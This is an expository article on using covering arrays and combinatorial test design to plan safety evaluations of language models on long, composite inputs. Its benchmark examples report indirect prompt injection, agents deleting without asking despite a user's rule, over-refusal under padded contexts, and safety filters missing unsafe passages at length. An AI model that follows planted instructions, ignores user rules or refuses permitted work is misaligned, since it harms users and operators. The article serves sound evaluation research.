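# Combinatorial Test Design for the Safety Evaluation of Long, Composite AI Inputs

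## Composite inputs, factors and combinations

Combinatorial testing is a method of choosing software tests. The tester lists the conditions that might affect a program, such as the browser, the operating system and the type of user account, then builds a small set of tests in which every small combination of those conditions (every pair, say) occurs at least once. Engineers developed the method for conventional programs, in which some faults appear only when two or three particular conditions occur together. Safety evaluators of large language models face a similar problem. A model may handle a long document and a misleading instruction separately, yet fail when the instruction appears in the middle of the document.

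### What a model receives

A *composite input* is everything a model receives for one reply. Someone who types a question into a chatbot sees only a small part of it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, defines a valid input as a list of messages, each with a role that shows its source. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, and user messages from the person typing. Assistant messages are the model's earlier replies, and tool messages are the output of programs the model has called, such as a web search. Any of these may contain text, and some contain images or audio.

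The parts differ in rank as well as origin. Under OpenAI's rules, a system instruction overrides one from the developer (called the "operator" below), and the operator's instruction overrides the user's. Tool results and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants it. The sentence "forward this file to the following address" is therefore a request when the user types it but data when it appears on a web page. A tester cannot tell from the sentence alone whether the model should act on it.

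### What counts as a safety failure

OpenAI distinguishes three ways in which an assistant can do harm. It may pursue the wrong goal, for example by deleting every file when the user wanted a tidier desktop, or by following a malicious instruction hidden in a website. It may understand the task but make a mistake, such as giving the wrong dose of a medicine. Or it may cause harm by doing exactly what the user or operator asked.

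To count failures, a tester needs a rule for sorting outcomes. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools over many turns, first classifies each case by whether the policy in force permits the action at that moment. If it does, the agent either completes the task safely or refuses without good reason (over-refusal). If the policy prohibits the action, the agent either refuses correctly or carries it out (unsafe completion). A fifth label, indeterminate, covers runs that broke down for technical reasons. The same request can move from permitted to prohibited during a conversation, such as when an authorisation expires.

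A *safety failure* is a reply or action that crosses a limit set by the rules in force for that input, whether the cause is obedience, error or deception by a third party. Over-refusal is also a fault, but it needs a separate count because a model that refused everything would have no safety failures. A *judge*, which can be a person, a program or another model, decides which outcome occurred.

Refusal rates alone are a poor guide to a model's safety on long inputs. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave agents harmful and harmless tasks and padded the input with up to 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). With random padding after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40%. Its score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40% over the same range, and the researchers suspect that something other than safety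 training caused many of the refusals, so the rise may not be a safety improvement. Under the same padding, Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate started at about 80% and fell as the padding grew. Testers therefore cannot assume in advance whether a longer input will make a given model refuse more or less.

### Factors, levels and combinations

A *factor* is one property of the input that the tester varies, and its *levels* are the values it can take in the tests. Context length, for example, could be any number of tokens, so the tester has to choose a few lengths as levels. The table uses ten factors with three levels each to describe the inputs to an assistant that reads documents and answers questions about them. The "critical passage" is the part of the material that the safety of the reply depends on, such as a hidden command or someone's private data.

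| Factor | Base level | Second level | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator instruction | role only | role and a privacy rule | role and a rule to ask before acting |
| Context length | 5,000 tokens | 50,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
| Place of the critical passage | beginning | middle | end |
| Source that carries it | uploaded file | web page | email |
| Language | English | Chinese | Swahili |
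| Number of earlier turns | 0 | 5 | 30 |
| Modality | text | scanned image | audio |
| Conflict between instructions | none | user against operator | document against user |
| Type of request | summary | question | action with a tool |
| Phrasing | neutral | urgent | roundabout |

These factors and levels are only an illustration, and choosing them well for a real system is a separate problem. Some factors can determine whether an input is dangerous only in combination. *MCBench* (2026), for example, consists of paired safe and unsafe scenarios in which a model has to combine an image, an audio clip and an utterance to judge whether the situation is dangerous. Testing the image alone would not show whether the model can do this.

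Each test picks one level from every row of the table. Any level here can occur with any level of the other factors, so ten factors with three levels each give 3^10 = 59,049 different tests. Running each test once, at one minute per test, would take 41 days, and an eleventh factor with three levels would triple that time.

The numbers are much smaller when the tester considers only a few factors at a time. A *t-way combination* is a choice of one level for each of t factors. "200,000 tokens, with the critical passage in the middle" is a 2-way combination, or pair, and adding "in Swahili" makes it a triple. With k factors of v levels each, there are C(k, t) × vᵗ t-way combinations, where C(k, t) is the number of ways to choose t factors out of k. For ten factors with three levels each, there are 45 ways to choose two factors and 3 × 3 = 9 combinations of levels for each choice, which makes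 405 pairs. There are 120 ways to choose three factors and 27 combinations of levels for each, which makes 3,240 triples.

One test also checks many combinations. Because it sets all ten factors, it contains one pair of values for each of the 45 pairs of factors and one triple of values for each of the 120 sets of three factors.

### Varying one factor at a time

An obvious way to run fewer tests is to start from a base case and change one factor in each further test. In the running example, the base case sets each factor to the level in the base-level column. Each of the ten factors has two other levels, so the plan takes 1 + 10 × 2 = 21 tests.

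The advantage of this design is that a change in the result has only one candidate cause. *MINE* (2026) uses it to test defences against indirect prompt injection, the planting of instructions in material that a model will read. Its benchmark has 694 items, each in a short version and a version expanded to about 4,000 words on the same topic. Because both versions cover the same items, any difference between their scores comes from the expansion.

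For any two factors, such as context length and place of the passage, the 21 tests cover five of the nine possible pairs of values: one with both factors at base, two with only the length changed, and two with only the place changed. Over all 45 pairs of factors, the tests cover 225 of the 405 pairs of values. The 180 missing pairs are exactly those in which both factors have changed. Coverage is lower for triples, at 7 of every 27, or 840 of 3,240.

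*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the missing pair is the one that matters. A user tells an agent to clean up an inbox but to ask before deleting anything. Later, after other harmless tasks, the user asks the agent to resume the cleanup. The researchers varied whether the history in between was short or long, and whether the user repeated the safety rule on resuming or relied on the earlier statement of it. They built 103 such scenarios, covering email, finance, files and other tool use, and ran each one five times in each of the four conditions. None involved an attacker. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent finished the task but broke the rule.

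| Model | Short history, rule repeated (base) | Short history, rule not repeated | Long history, rule repeated | Long history, rule not repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 12.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 8.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.5 | 4.1 | 2.5 | 31.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0 | 4.9 | 17.5 | 25.0 |

A tester who varied one factor at a time would run only the first three conditions. For GPT-5.5, that tester would report a 1% failure rate in each and conclude that neither a long history nor an unrepeated rule does any harm. The tester would miss the fourth condition, which combines the two and has twelve times as many failures.

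The pattern did not hold for Llama-3.1-8B, a small and older model, which already broke the rule in 17.5% of runs when only the history was long. The smaller test plan would therefore have caught its failure. The long histories also differed from the short ones in both number of turns (56 to 160) and tokens (about 6,000), which are separate factors in the running example, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

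### How hand-built benchmarks are laid out

Most safety benchmarks for long inputs did not start from a list of factors. For example, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built LongSafety to test models on open-ended tasks with long documents. They gathered documents by keyword, drew up three candidate instructions for each and kept the riskiest. The 1,543 samples are sorted by seven kinds of safety issue and six types of task. Each sample runs twice, with the instruction before the document and then after it, and counts as safe only if both replies are safe.

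LongSafety deliberately varies three factors: issue, task type and placement of the instruction. Issue and task type form 42 pairs, with an average of about 37 samples per pair, and every sample is tested with both placements. The scoring rule merges the results for the two placements, so readers cannot tell from the combined score which one produced a failure.

Other properties depend on whichever document the search found. The main set does not control the document's length or the position of the sensitive passage. Lu and colleagues varied length and the relevance of the surrounding text only in side experiments on 200 and 400 samples. Because they chose each instruction for its risk, phrasing and document change together from sample to sample, and a reader cannot separate their effects. Each sample consists of a document and an instruction, so it cannot include earlier turns or a conflict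 between operator and user. These limits don't make the benchmark a bad measure of how often models fail on risky long documents. But a particular combination, such as a long document with the dangerous passage near the end, may be common in the set or absent from it, and a reader cannot tell which from the total of 1,543 samples.

Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, took the opposite course and assembled their inputs from parts. They mixed harmful and harmless sentences from social media into numbered lists and asked three small open models to pick out the harmful ones. Four factors varied:

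- length, from 600 to 6,000 tokens in the main experiments
- the harmful share of the text, from 5% to 50%
- the place of the harmful sentences (beginning, middle, end or spread throughout)
- their type (explicit, implicit or both)

Each setting had 128 runs with different sentences. The main result is that models find a smaller share of the harmful sentences as the input grows. They also find explicit harm more reliably than implicit harm, and usually do best when the harmful sentences come at the beginning.

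Four factors with four, four, four and three levels make 192 settings, few enough to test in full. But the published comparison of positions uses only inputs of 1,500 tokens in which a quarter of the content is harmful, with both types of harm mixed. The comparison of types uses the same length and harmful share. The two comparisons therefore do not show whether implicit harm at the end of a 6,000-token input is harder to find than the separate effects would suggest. The task also differs from the one that matters most here, because a model can overlook a hateful sentence in a list without writing an unsafe reply.

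Newer work crosses its factors more fully. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) placed a short labelled passage in neutral text from Wikipedia, using 80 combinations of eight lengths, five positions and two kinds of filler, in a set of 30,400 samples. It tested 15 safety filters, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. On average, the filters caught 76% of unsafe passages in inputs of 256 words and 25% in inputs of 32,768 words. *LongGuard* then filled the long inputs with copies of the unsafe passage instead of neutral text, and the catch rate fell only from 85% to 68%. Most of the apparent effect of length was therefore due to dilution, the shrinking share of the input that is unsafe. The 80 combinations alone would not have revealed this, because the unsafe share shrinks with length in all of them.

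Full crossing soon becomes impossible as the number of factors grows from three towards ten. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, reached that limit by repeating a single choice. They let a conversation branch in two at every message and could practically follow every branch for only eleven messages, which gives 2,048 paths. Beyond that, they sampled individual paths. The share of safe replies fell from 85–100% at the first turn to 38–61% at the end of the full trees, and to 15–44% after 101 messages on the sampled paths.

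In the running example, the 21 one-at-a-time tests contain 21 × 45 = 945 pairs, more than twice the 405 that exist. They still miss 180 of the 405 because most of the 945 are repeats. Every pair of base levels, for instance, occurs 17 times. A table of tests that spreads its combinations more evenly, called a covering array, could include every pair without using more tests. But including every pair does not guarantee finding every failure, and a language model is not a conventional program. The question is whether a small, systematic set of tests can stand in for all 59,049 combinations.

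## Covering arrays: definition, size and construction

A *covering array* is a table of tests in which every combination of levels for any t factors appears in at least one row. Each row is a test, each column is a factor, and each cell gives the test's level for that factor. CA(N; t, k, v) denotes a covering array with N tests, strength t, k factors and v levels per factor, so any t columns contain all vᵗ combinations of levels. CAN(t, k, v) is the smallest N for which such an array exists.

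An array of strength 2, or pairwise array, covers every pair, and an array of strength 3 covers every triple. Each pair is part of some triple, so an array of strength 3 also covers every pair.

### A four-test example

Three factors from the running example, each limited to two levels, give eight possible tests. The factors are context length (0 for 5,000 tokens, 1 for 200,000), position of the critical passage (0 for the beginning, 1 for the end) and language (0 for English, 1 for Swahili). These four tests cover every pair.

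| Test | Length | Place | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (5,000 tokens) | 0 (beginning) | 0 (English) |
| 2 | 0 (5,000 tokens) | 1 (end) | 1 (Swahili) |
| 3 | 1 (200,000 tokens) | 0 (beginning) | 1 (Swahili) |
| 4 | 1 (200,000 tokens) | 1 (end) | 0 (English) |

Reading two columns at a time from top to bottom confirms this. Length and place give 00, 01, 10, 11. Length and language give 00, 01, 11, 10. Place and language give 00, 11, 01, 10. All four pairs of values appear in each case.

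The table contains only four of the eight triples. No test combines a long document, the passage at the end and Swahili, so the tests would miss a failure that needs all three. The right strength therefore depends on how many conditions failures usually need.

### How many tests an array needs

An array needs at least vᵗ tests, because any t columns must contain vᵗ different combinations and each row contains only one of them. Ten three-level factors therefore need at least 9 tests to cover all pairs and 27 to cover all triples.

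For fixed t and v, the minimum number of tests grows only with the logarithm of k, the number of factors. It cannot grow more slowly, because no two columns may be identical. If length and language had the same entry in every row, a long English input would never occur. Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*, prove this for two-level factors, and the same argument works for any number of levels. N rows allow at most v^N different columns, so k factors need at least log k / log v tests. The comparison with random tests below shows that some multiple of log k is always enough.

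When every factor has two levels, the maximum number of factors whose pairwise combinations N tests can cover is exactly C(N−1, ⌈N/2⌉), where ⌈N/2⌉ is N/2 rounded up. Serra and colleagues credit this theorem to Alfréd Rényi (1970), Gyula Katona (1973), and Daniel Kleitman and Joel Spencer (1973).

| Tests | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most two-level factors | 3 | 4 | 10 | 15 | 35 | 56 | 126 |

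Ten tests thus cover every pair among 126 factors, which have 2^126 (about 10^38) combinations in all. Kleitman and Spencer's construction is short enough to give in full. Fill the first row with ones. In the remaining N−1 rows, give each column ⌊N/2⌋−1 further ones (⌊N/2⌋ means rounded down), and place them differently in each column. Now take any two columns:

- The first row supplies the pair 11.
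- Both columns have the same number of ones in different places, so each has a one somewhere that the other has a zero. That supplies 10 and 01.
- Together the two columns have at most N−2 ones to place in the N−1 remaining rows, so in some row both have a zero. That supplies 00.

With N = 4 this gives the rows 111, 100, 010 and 001, which is the table above with zeros and ones swapped. Proving that no table can do better is harder and relies on theorems about families of sets.

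With more than two levels, or a strength above 2, the exact minimum is rarely known. Wagner, Colbourn and Simos (2022) note that it is known for only a very limited number of cases, and that the rest have only upper and lower bounds. For pairs of three-level factors, Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues (2019), in *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays*, list the minimum as 11 tests for five factors, 12 for six or seven, 13 for eight or nine, and 14 for ten. So 14 tests can cover all 405 pairs in the running example, whereas varying one factor at a time took 21 tests and missed 180 of the pairs.

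For triples, the smallest known array for ten three-level factors has 45 tests. Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues (2010), in *Covering and radius-covering arrays*, found a 45-test array for twelve three-level factors, and deleting two of its columns leaves an array for ten. They started with 15 rows, raised every level by one (with the highest level wrapping round to the lowest) to get 15 more, and raised every level again to get the last 15. They also proved that even five three-level factors need at least 33 tests for triples, so the minimum for ten is between 33 and 45. At one minute per test, 45 tests take 45 minutes, while all 59,049 possible tests would take 41 days.

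### Comparison with random tests

A tester could skip the mathematics and pick the levels at random. A random test contains a given t-way combination with probability v^−t, so N independent random tests all miss it with probability

(1 − v^−t)^N.

When each factor has three levels, a random test has a 1 in 9 chance of containing a given pair of values. Fifteen random tests miss that pair with probability (8/9)^15, or about 17%, so on average they leave about 69 of the 405 pairs untried. For triples the chance per test is 1 in 27, and 45 random tests leave about 593 of the 3,240 untried on average. Random testing therefore covers most combinations, but a covering array of the same size would cover all of them.

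The same formula shows that small arrays must exist. By the union bound, the chance that at least one pair is missing is at most the sum of the chances for the individual pairs. For 51 random tests that sum is 405 × (8/9)^51 ≈ 0.997. Since this is below 1, 51 random tests have some chance of covering every pair, so at least one set of 51 must do so. A tester who drew 51 random tests would still miss about one pair on average, and would need 91 to be 99% sure of covering them all.

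An array of N tests exists whenever C(k, t) × vᵗ × (1 − v^−t)^N is less than 1. The number of combinations grows like a power of k, while the probability of missing a given combination shrinks exponentially with N, so N only has to grow in proportion to log k. For pairs of three-level factors, the bound gives 51 tests for ten factors, 64 for twenty and 76 for forty.

Choosing each test to cover pairs that the earlier ones missed does better. Averaged over all possible tests, a test contains one ninth of the pairs still uncovered, so some test must contain at least that many. The first test covers 45 pairs and leaves 360, and the next can cover at least 40 of those. Since each test covers a whole number of pairs, continuing this way covers them all in at most 38 tests. According to *Two-stage algorithms for covering array construction* (2016), finding the best next test is NP-hard, meaning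 that no known method stays fast on every large case. Even always choosing the best next test does not guarantee the smallest array, so practical generators settle for a good one.

### Building an array one factor at a time

IPOG, a widely used algorithm, adds factors instead of tests. Lei, Kacker and colleagues, in *IPOG/IPOG-D*, describe it as an extension of an earlier pairwise method, In-Parameter-Order, to combinations of any size. It works as follows:

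1. Write down all vᵗ combinations of the first t factors, one per row.
2. Add a column for the next factor. Go down the rows and give each one the level that covers the most combinations not yet covered.
3. If some combinations are still missing, add rows for them. Put several into one row where they fit together, and leave cells that do not matter blank.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each remaining factor, filling blanks with whatever levels turn out to be useful.

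For pairs of the two-level factors above, step 1 lists the rows 00, 01, 10 and 11 for length and place. Step 2 adds a language level to each row. The first row takes level 0, and the second and third take level 1, because level 0 would repeat a pair from the first row. The fourth takes level 0, which covers two new pairs, while level 1 would cover none. The result is the four-test table, which covers every pair.

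Adding phrasing (0 for neutral, 1 for urgent) creates 12 pairs with the other three factors. The first row takes 0 and the second takes 1, each covering three new pairs. In the third row, either level would cover two new pairs, and in this example the algorithm picks 1. In the fourth row, level 0 covers two new pairs and level 1 covers only one, so it picks 0. Swahili with neutral phrasing and English with urgent phrasing are still missing. These two pairs cannot share a row, so the array grows to six tests.

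| Test | Length | Place | Language | Phrasing (IPOG) | Phrasing (best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 (IPOG) | blank | blank | 1 | 0 | |
| 6 (IPOG) | blank | blank | 0 | 1 | |
| 5 (best) | 1 | 1 | 1 | | 0 |

Five tests would have been enough. If the fourth row takes level 1, the apparently worse choice, three pairs are missing instead of two, but all three involve neutral phrasing, so one more row can cover them all. NIST, the US standards institute, prints this five-row array in its introduction to the subject. IPOG does not produce it because it chooses each level based only on the current row.

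Testers can sometimes use a ready-made covering array instead of running an algorithm. *Implementing arrays for fault detection in R software* (Grömping, 2024) reports 21,964 of them in NIST's online library, with strengths from 2 to 6 and up to six levels per factor. Grömping warns in a later talk, *Covering Arrays for Practitioners*, that some are much larger than the smallest known arrays with the same parameters. The library's arrays are also built for factors that all have the same number of levels and whose levels can be combined freely, conditions that real inputs rarely meet.

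### Constraints

If the assistant in the running example accepts only short recordings, a 200,000-token audio input cannot exist, so a constraint must exclude that pair of values. Mercan and Yilmaz (2016), in *Towards Unified Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, account for such constraints by requiring every test to be valid and every valid t-way combination to appear in at least one test.

Constraints have to be applied while the array is being built, not by deleting invalid rows afterward. Each test in the example contains 45 pairs, so deleting a test to remove one forbidden pair may also remove the only appearance of some of the other 44. Mercan and Yilmaz take the required combinations one by one and use a constraint solver (a program that looks for values satisfying a set of rules) to check whether each can join an existing group without breaking a rule. If a combination can't join any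 group, it starts a new one. At the end, the solver turns each group into one complete test.

Constraints can also imply other, unstated constraints. If every audio input must be short, and every short input must come from an uploaded file, an audio input cannot come from a web page. A generator that does not detect these implied constraints may search indefinitely for a test that cannot exist. Constraints can also contradict each other so that no valid test remains. Serra and colleagues generated 300 random problems with two-level factors and forbidden pairs, and 76 of them had no solution. ACTS, a popular generator, still returned an array for each of the 76. A tester who writes many constraints should check that at least one test satisfies all of them before trusting the output.

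Serra and colleagues show that forbidding pairs of values can either reduce or increase the number of tests needed, even though it leaves fewer pairs to cover. Take three two-level factors and forbid any two of them from both being 0. Three tests (011, 101 and 110) then cover every allowed pair, instead of the usual four. Now add a fourth two-level factor with no constraints. Each of the first three factors must be 0 in at least two tests, once with each level of the new factor, and no test can have two of them at 0. This requires six tests, one more than the usual five.

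### Unequal levels and extra strength where it matters

Factors often have different numbers of levels. The lower bound on the number of tests is then the product of the t largest numbers of levels, as Colbourn notes in a survey of the field. Grömping gives an example with six factors that have 2, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8 levels. These factors allow 3,360 different tests and have 287 pairs of levels to cover. The two largest factors have 7 × 8 = 56 pairs, so a pairwise array needs at least 56 tests, and Grömping shows one with exactly 56. At least 600 two-level factors fit into those same 56 tests.

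Adding levels to a factor usually increases the number of tests more than adding factors does. If context length in the running example had eight levels instead of three, the minimum would rise from 14 tests to at least 24, because length and any other factor would form 8 × 3 pairs, each of which needs a separate test.

A tester may also want higher strength for a few factors. Grömping mentions this option, in which some factors get triples and the rest only pairs. Suppose that the tester suspects context length, place of the passage, source and conflict between instructions of interacting, and wants every triple among these four but only pairs elsewhere. Three of these factors already have 27 triples, so at least 27 tests are necessary. In this case 27 are also enough, and the tester can write them out by hand:

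- Number the tests by three digits a, b and c, each 0, 1 or 2. This gives 27 tests.
- Give the four suspected factors the levels a, b, c and a+b+c.
- Give the other six factors the levels a+b, a+2b, a+c, a+2c, b+c and b+2c.
- Replace each sum with its remainder on division by 3.

Each of the 405 pairs now appears exactly three times, and each triple among the four suspected factors appears exactly once. The table also contains 2,844 (88%) of the 3,240 triples among all the factors, with 18 fewer tests than the best known array that covers every triple. The missing triples come from sets of factors such as a, b and a+b, where the levels of two factors determine the level of the third. The recipe works only without constraints.

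### Orthogonal arrays

That 27-test table is an example of an *orthogonal array*, which people often confuse with a covering array. An orthogonal array must contain every t-way combination the same number of times, a number Colbourn and colleagues call the index, λ. The 27-test table has strength 2 and index 3. A covering array needs to contain each combination only at least once, so every orthogonal array is a covering array, but most covering arrays are not orthogonal.

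A covering array is sometimes also an orthogonal array. The four-test table at the start contains every pair exactly once, so it is orthogonal with index 1. With three levels, nine tests can do the same for up to four factors. For ten three-level factors, the smallest covering array has 14 tests, but an orthogonal array needs 27, because its number of tests must be a multiple of nine and, by a classical bound of the statistician C. R. Rao, at least 1 + 10 × 2 = 21.

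The gap widens when the factors have different numbers of levels. In Grömping's example with 2, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8 levels, the number of tests must be divisible by the product of every pair of level counts, such as 2 × 8, 3 × 5 and 7 × 8. The smallest such number is 1,680, thirty times the size of the covering array.

Equal repetition helps estimate how much each factor changes the failure rate on average. It is wasteful when the same test always gives the same result, as Grömping assumes for ordinary software, and the only aim is to try each combination. A language model may answer the same input differently each time, so covering a combination more than once has some value even if the repetition is not exactly equal.

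### What integer programming adds

Most generators, including IPOG, are greedy, meaning that they choose whatever looks best at each step. Two papers from 2026 use integer programming instead. The tester describes the problem using linear inequalities over whole-number variables, which are usually 0 or 1. A general-purpose solver then searches for the best solution and can prove that no better one exists.

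Serra and colleagues present what they describe as the first exact method, other than enumeration, for pairs of two-level factors with forbidden pairs. It fixes a number of tests, uses the solver to check whether a valid array of that size exists, and then tries one more or one fewer. They tried it on the 300 random problems, which had 10 to 50 factors and 1 to 80 forbidden pairs, with a limit of 30 minutes each. The exact method often ran out of time as the number of factors grew. A faster search based on the same theory solved more than twice as many problems, and it matched the proven minimum wherever the exact method had found one. In the solved cases, adding one to ten random constraints generally increased the minimum, while adding twenty or more sometimes lowered it. Testers would mainly use the method as a benchmark for other generators. It does not yet handle factors with three levels,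 so it cannot be applied to the running example.

*SeqTG* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) is designed for larger problems and does not guarantee a minimum number of tests. In 100 runs on random problems, greedy generators used about 40% of their tests to cover the last 10% of pairs. SeqTG therefore keeps most of the tests from a greedy generator and uses a solver to cover the remaining pairs, designing one test at a time.

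In the running example, the solver would have 30 variables for each test, one for every level of every factor, and exactly one per factor must equal 1. Each uncovered pair also has a variable, which can equal 1 only if the variables for both of its levels do. The solver maximises the weighted sum of these pair variables, with more weight on pairs from factors with many levels because those pairs are harder to fit in later. To forbid long audio inputs, the tester adds the inequality "audio + 200,000 tokens ≤ 1". The tester can also require a particular combination, such as one that caused an earlier incident. A final step removes any test made redundant by the others.

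For ten three-level factors, SeqTG needs 15 tests, one more than the proven minimum of 14. Yang and colleagues give two comparisons with older tools for this case, and the two disagree. One lists 12 tests for IPOG, which must be an error because it is below the minimum, and 15 for AETG, an older greedy generator. The other lists 20 tests for IPOG and shows the older tools needing 17 to 20.

On large problems the savings are modest. Yang and colleagues generated 100 constrained problems with 30 factors of 2 to 30 levels each. SeqTG averaged 1,089 tests, and PICT, Microsoft's greedy generator, averaged 1,116. In a separate trial, they kept 80% of PICT's tests and let the solver replace the rest, which shortened the test sets by 2.9% on average and took a median of about an hour and a half. Keeping 90% saved only 1.5% but took 35 seconds. For a set of 1,100 tests at one minute each, the slower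 setting would save about 32 minutes per run, so the time saved would exceed the time spent on the solver only around the third run. A team that tests every new version of a model might find the slower setting worthwhile, but for a single evaluation a greedy generator is good enough.

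## The interaction rule and the argument built on it

To choose the strength of a covering array, a tester needs to know how many conditions must be present at once for a system to fail. Before 1999 nobody had investigated how often failures need three or more conditions, according to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*. Researchers at NIST and NASA then went through old failure reports to count how many conditions each failure needed.

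### The FTFI number

*Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) defines the *failure-triggering fault interaction number*, or FTFI number, as the number of conditions required to trigger a failure. Its example is a microwave oven whose control module fails when the power is set to "High" and the time to 20 minutes. This failure has an FTFI number of 2, so a test set that contains every pair of settings would expose it.

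*Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) shows how such a failure can arise in code. A program checks whether the pressure is below 10 and, only if it is, checks whether the volume is above 300. If both conditions are met, the program reaches the faulty code, whatever its other inputs are. A test with a pressure of 5 and a volume of 100 does not reach it, and neither does a test with a pressure of 50 and a volume of 400.

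In the inbox experiment, most of GPT-5.5's failures also needed two conditions, a long history and a rule that wasn't repeated. Unlike the microwave oven, the model failed in only 12.4% of the runs where both conditions held.

### What the failure reports contain

In the first large study, Dolores Wallace and Richard Kuhn reviewed 15 years of medical device recalls collected by the US Food and Drug Administration. Only 109 of the 342 recalls of software-controlled devices included enough information to work out how many conditions it took to trigger each failure. Testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97% of those 109 failures. The other three required more than two conditions, and the most complex required four.

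Kuhn and Reilly (2002) studied the bug databases of two large open-source programs, the Mozilla web browser and the Apache web server. The databases covered early releases still under development. One or two conditions were enough to trigger more than 70% of the documented failures, and no failure needed more than six.

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo added 329 error reports from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, where developers were building and testing a large distributed system for scientific data. A single condition triggered 68% of these failures. Two conditions or fewer accounted for 93%, three or fewer for 98%, and four or fewer for all of them.

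The 2010 guide by Kuhn and colleagues lists these results alongside those of two other studies. One, from a doctoral dissertation, examined network security software. The other examined a module of TCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, in which researchers had planted the errors. The table gives the cumulative percentage of failures that need at most the stated number of conditions to occur.

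| System | 1 condition | 2 or fewer | 3 or fewer | 4 or fewer | 5 or fewer | 6 or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| TCAS (planted errors) | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

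The *interaction rule*, a generalisation from this table, is that one or two conditions trigger most software failures, and progressively fewer failures need three or more. Every row shows this pattern, with a maximum of four to six conditions, but the share of failures that one or two conditions trigger varies a good deal. A pairwise array is certain to contain the trigger for 97% of the medical failures but only 62% of the network security failures. The organisers of the 2026 International Workshop on Combinatorial Testing (IWCT) therefore describe pairwise testing as usually not sufficient.

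NASA's Remote Agent provides weaker evidence for the method. This expert system planned the operations of the Deep Space 1 spacecraft without human intervention, which makes it the closest of these programs to a modern AI agent. Testing all pairs of input values caught over 80% of the bugs that caused the planner to produce an incorrect plan or no plan, but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interfaces. The study did not test combinations of more than two values, so it is unknown how many conditions the missed bugs needed, or whether the pairwise tests missed them for some other reason.

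At the other extreme, Kuhn and colleagues examined 3,045 reports of denial-of-service vulnerabilities, flaws that let an attacker make a system unavailable. A single condition was enough to trigger 93% of them, and none needed more than three. The type of failure can evidently matter as much as the type of program, so a tester who uses this literature to choose an interaction strength should rely on the most similar case.

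### Why so few conditions might be enough

The interaction rule may hold because programmers rarely write decisions that depend on many variables. Kuhn and colleagues looked at 7,685 "if" and "while" statements from five airborne systems. Of these, 74.1% involved one variable, 93.7% at most two and 98.2% at most three. One statement involved 15 variables and another involved 19.

These figures are close to those for the NASA database, but failures in the other programs generally needed more conditions than the statements did. Nested checks may be part of the reason. In the pressure and volume example, each check involves a single variable, but the program has to pass both before it fails. Kuhn and colleagues also suggest that testing and use remove the easy failures first and leave the ones that need more conditions.

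Nobody wrote a language model's behaviour as a list of such checks, so this explanation does not apply to language models. Any similar rule for them needs its own evidence.

### The argument in four premises

If *t* or fewer conditions trigger every failure, then a test set that contains every t-way combination can do the work of testing everything. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo call such testing "pseudoexhaustive" when each test value stands for a range of values, and NIST uses the phrase "effectively exhaustive". The full argument needs four premises:

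1. The input model contains every condition that matters.
2. Every failure needs at most t conditions.
3. A test containing those conditions fails.
4. The verdict on each test is right.

Therefore, if every test in a strength-t suite passes, no failure is left in the modelled space.

Suppose, for contradiction, that the suite has passed but some input in the modelled space still causes a failure. By premise 2, at most t conditions trigger that failure, and by premise 1, each of them is a level of some factor. A strength-t array contains every allowed combination of t levels, so at least one test contains the trigger. By premise 3, that test fails, and by premise 4, the judge reports the failure. This contradicts the assumption that the suite passed.

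If all four premises held at t = 3 for the assistant in the running example, 45 tests would settle the question for all 59,049 inputs. Strengths 4, 5 and 6 need at least 81, 243 and 729 tests respectively, and real arrays are larger than these minimums. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo describe a larger case, a device with 20 inputs of 10 values each, which has 10^20 possible tests and 48,450,000 four-way combinations. Each test contains 4,845 of those combinations, so covering them all takes at least 10,000 tests, and in practice perhaps 20,000. An existing tool covered all pairs with 180 tests.

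Since nobody can know t in advance, they suggest estimating it from the failure history of similar systems and adding a margin. If no failure in a long record for some type of application needed more than four conditions, the tester would cover all five-way combinations.

### What happens when a premise is false

*The input model omits a factor or level.* Suppose the assistant reveals private data only when the user claims to be an administrator. The running example has no factor for this claim, so all 59,049 tests could pass if none of them includes it. A missing level can also hide a failure. The example tests context lengths of 5,000, 50,000 and 200,000 tokens, so it would miss a failure that occurs only at lengths around 100,000.

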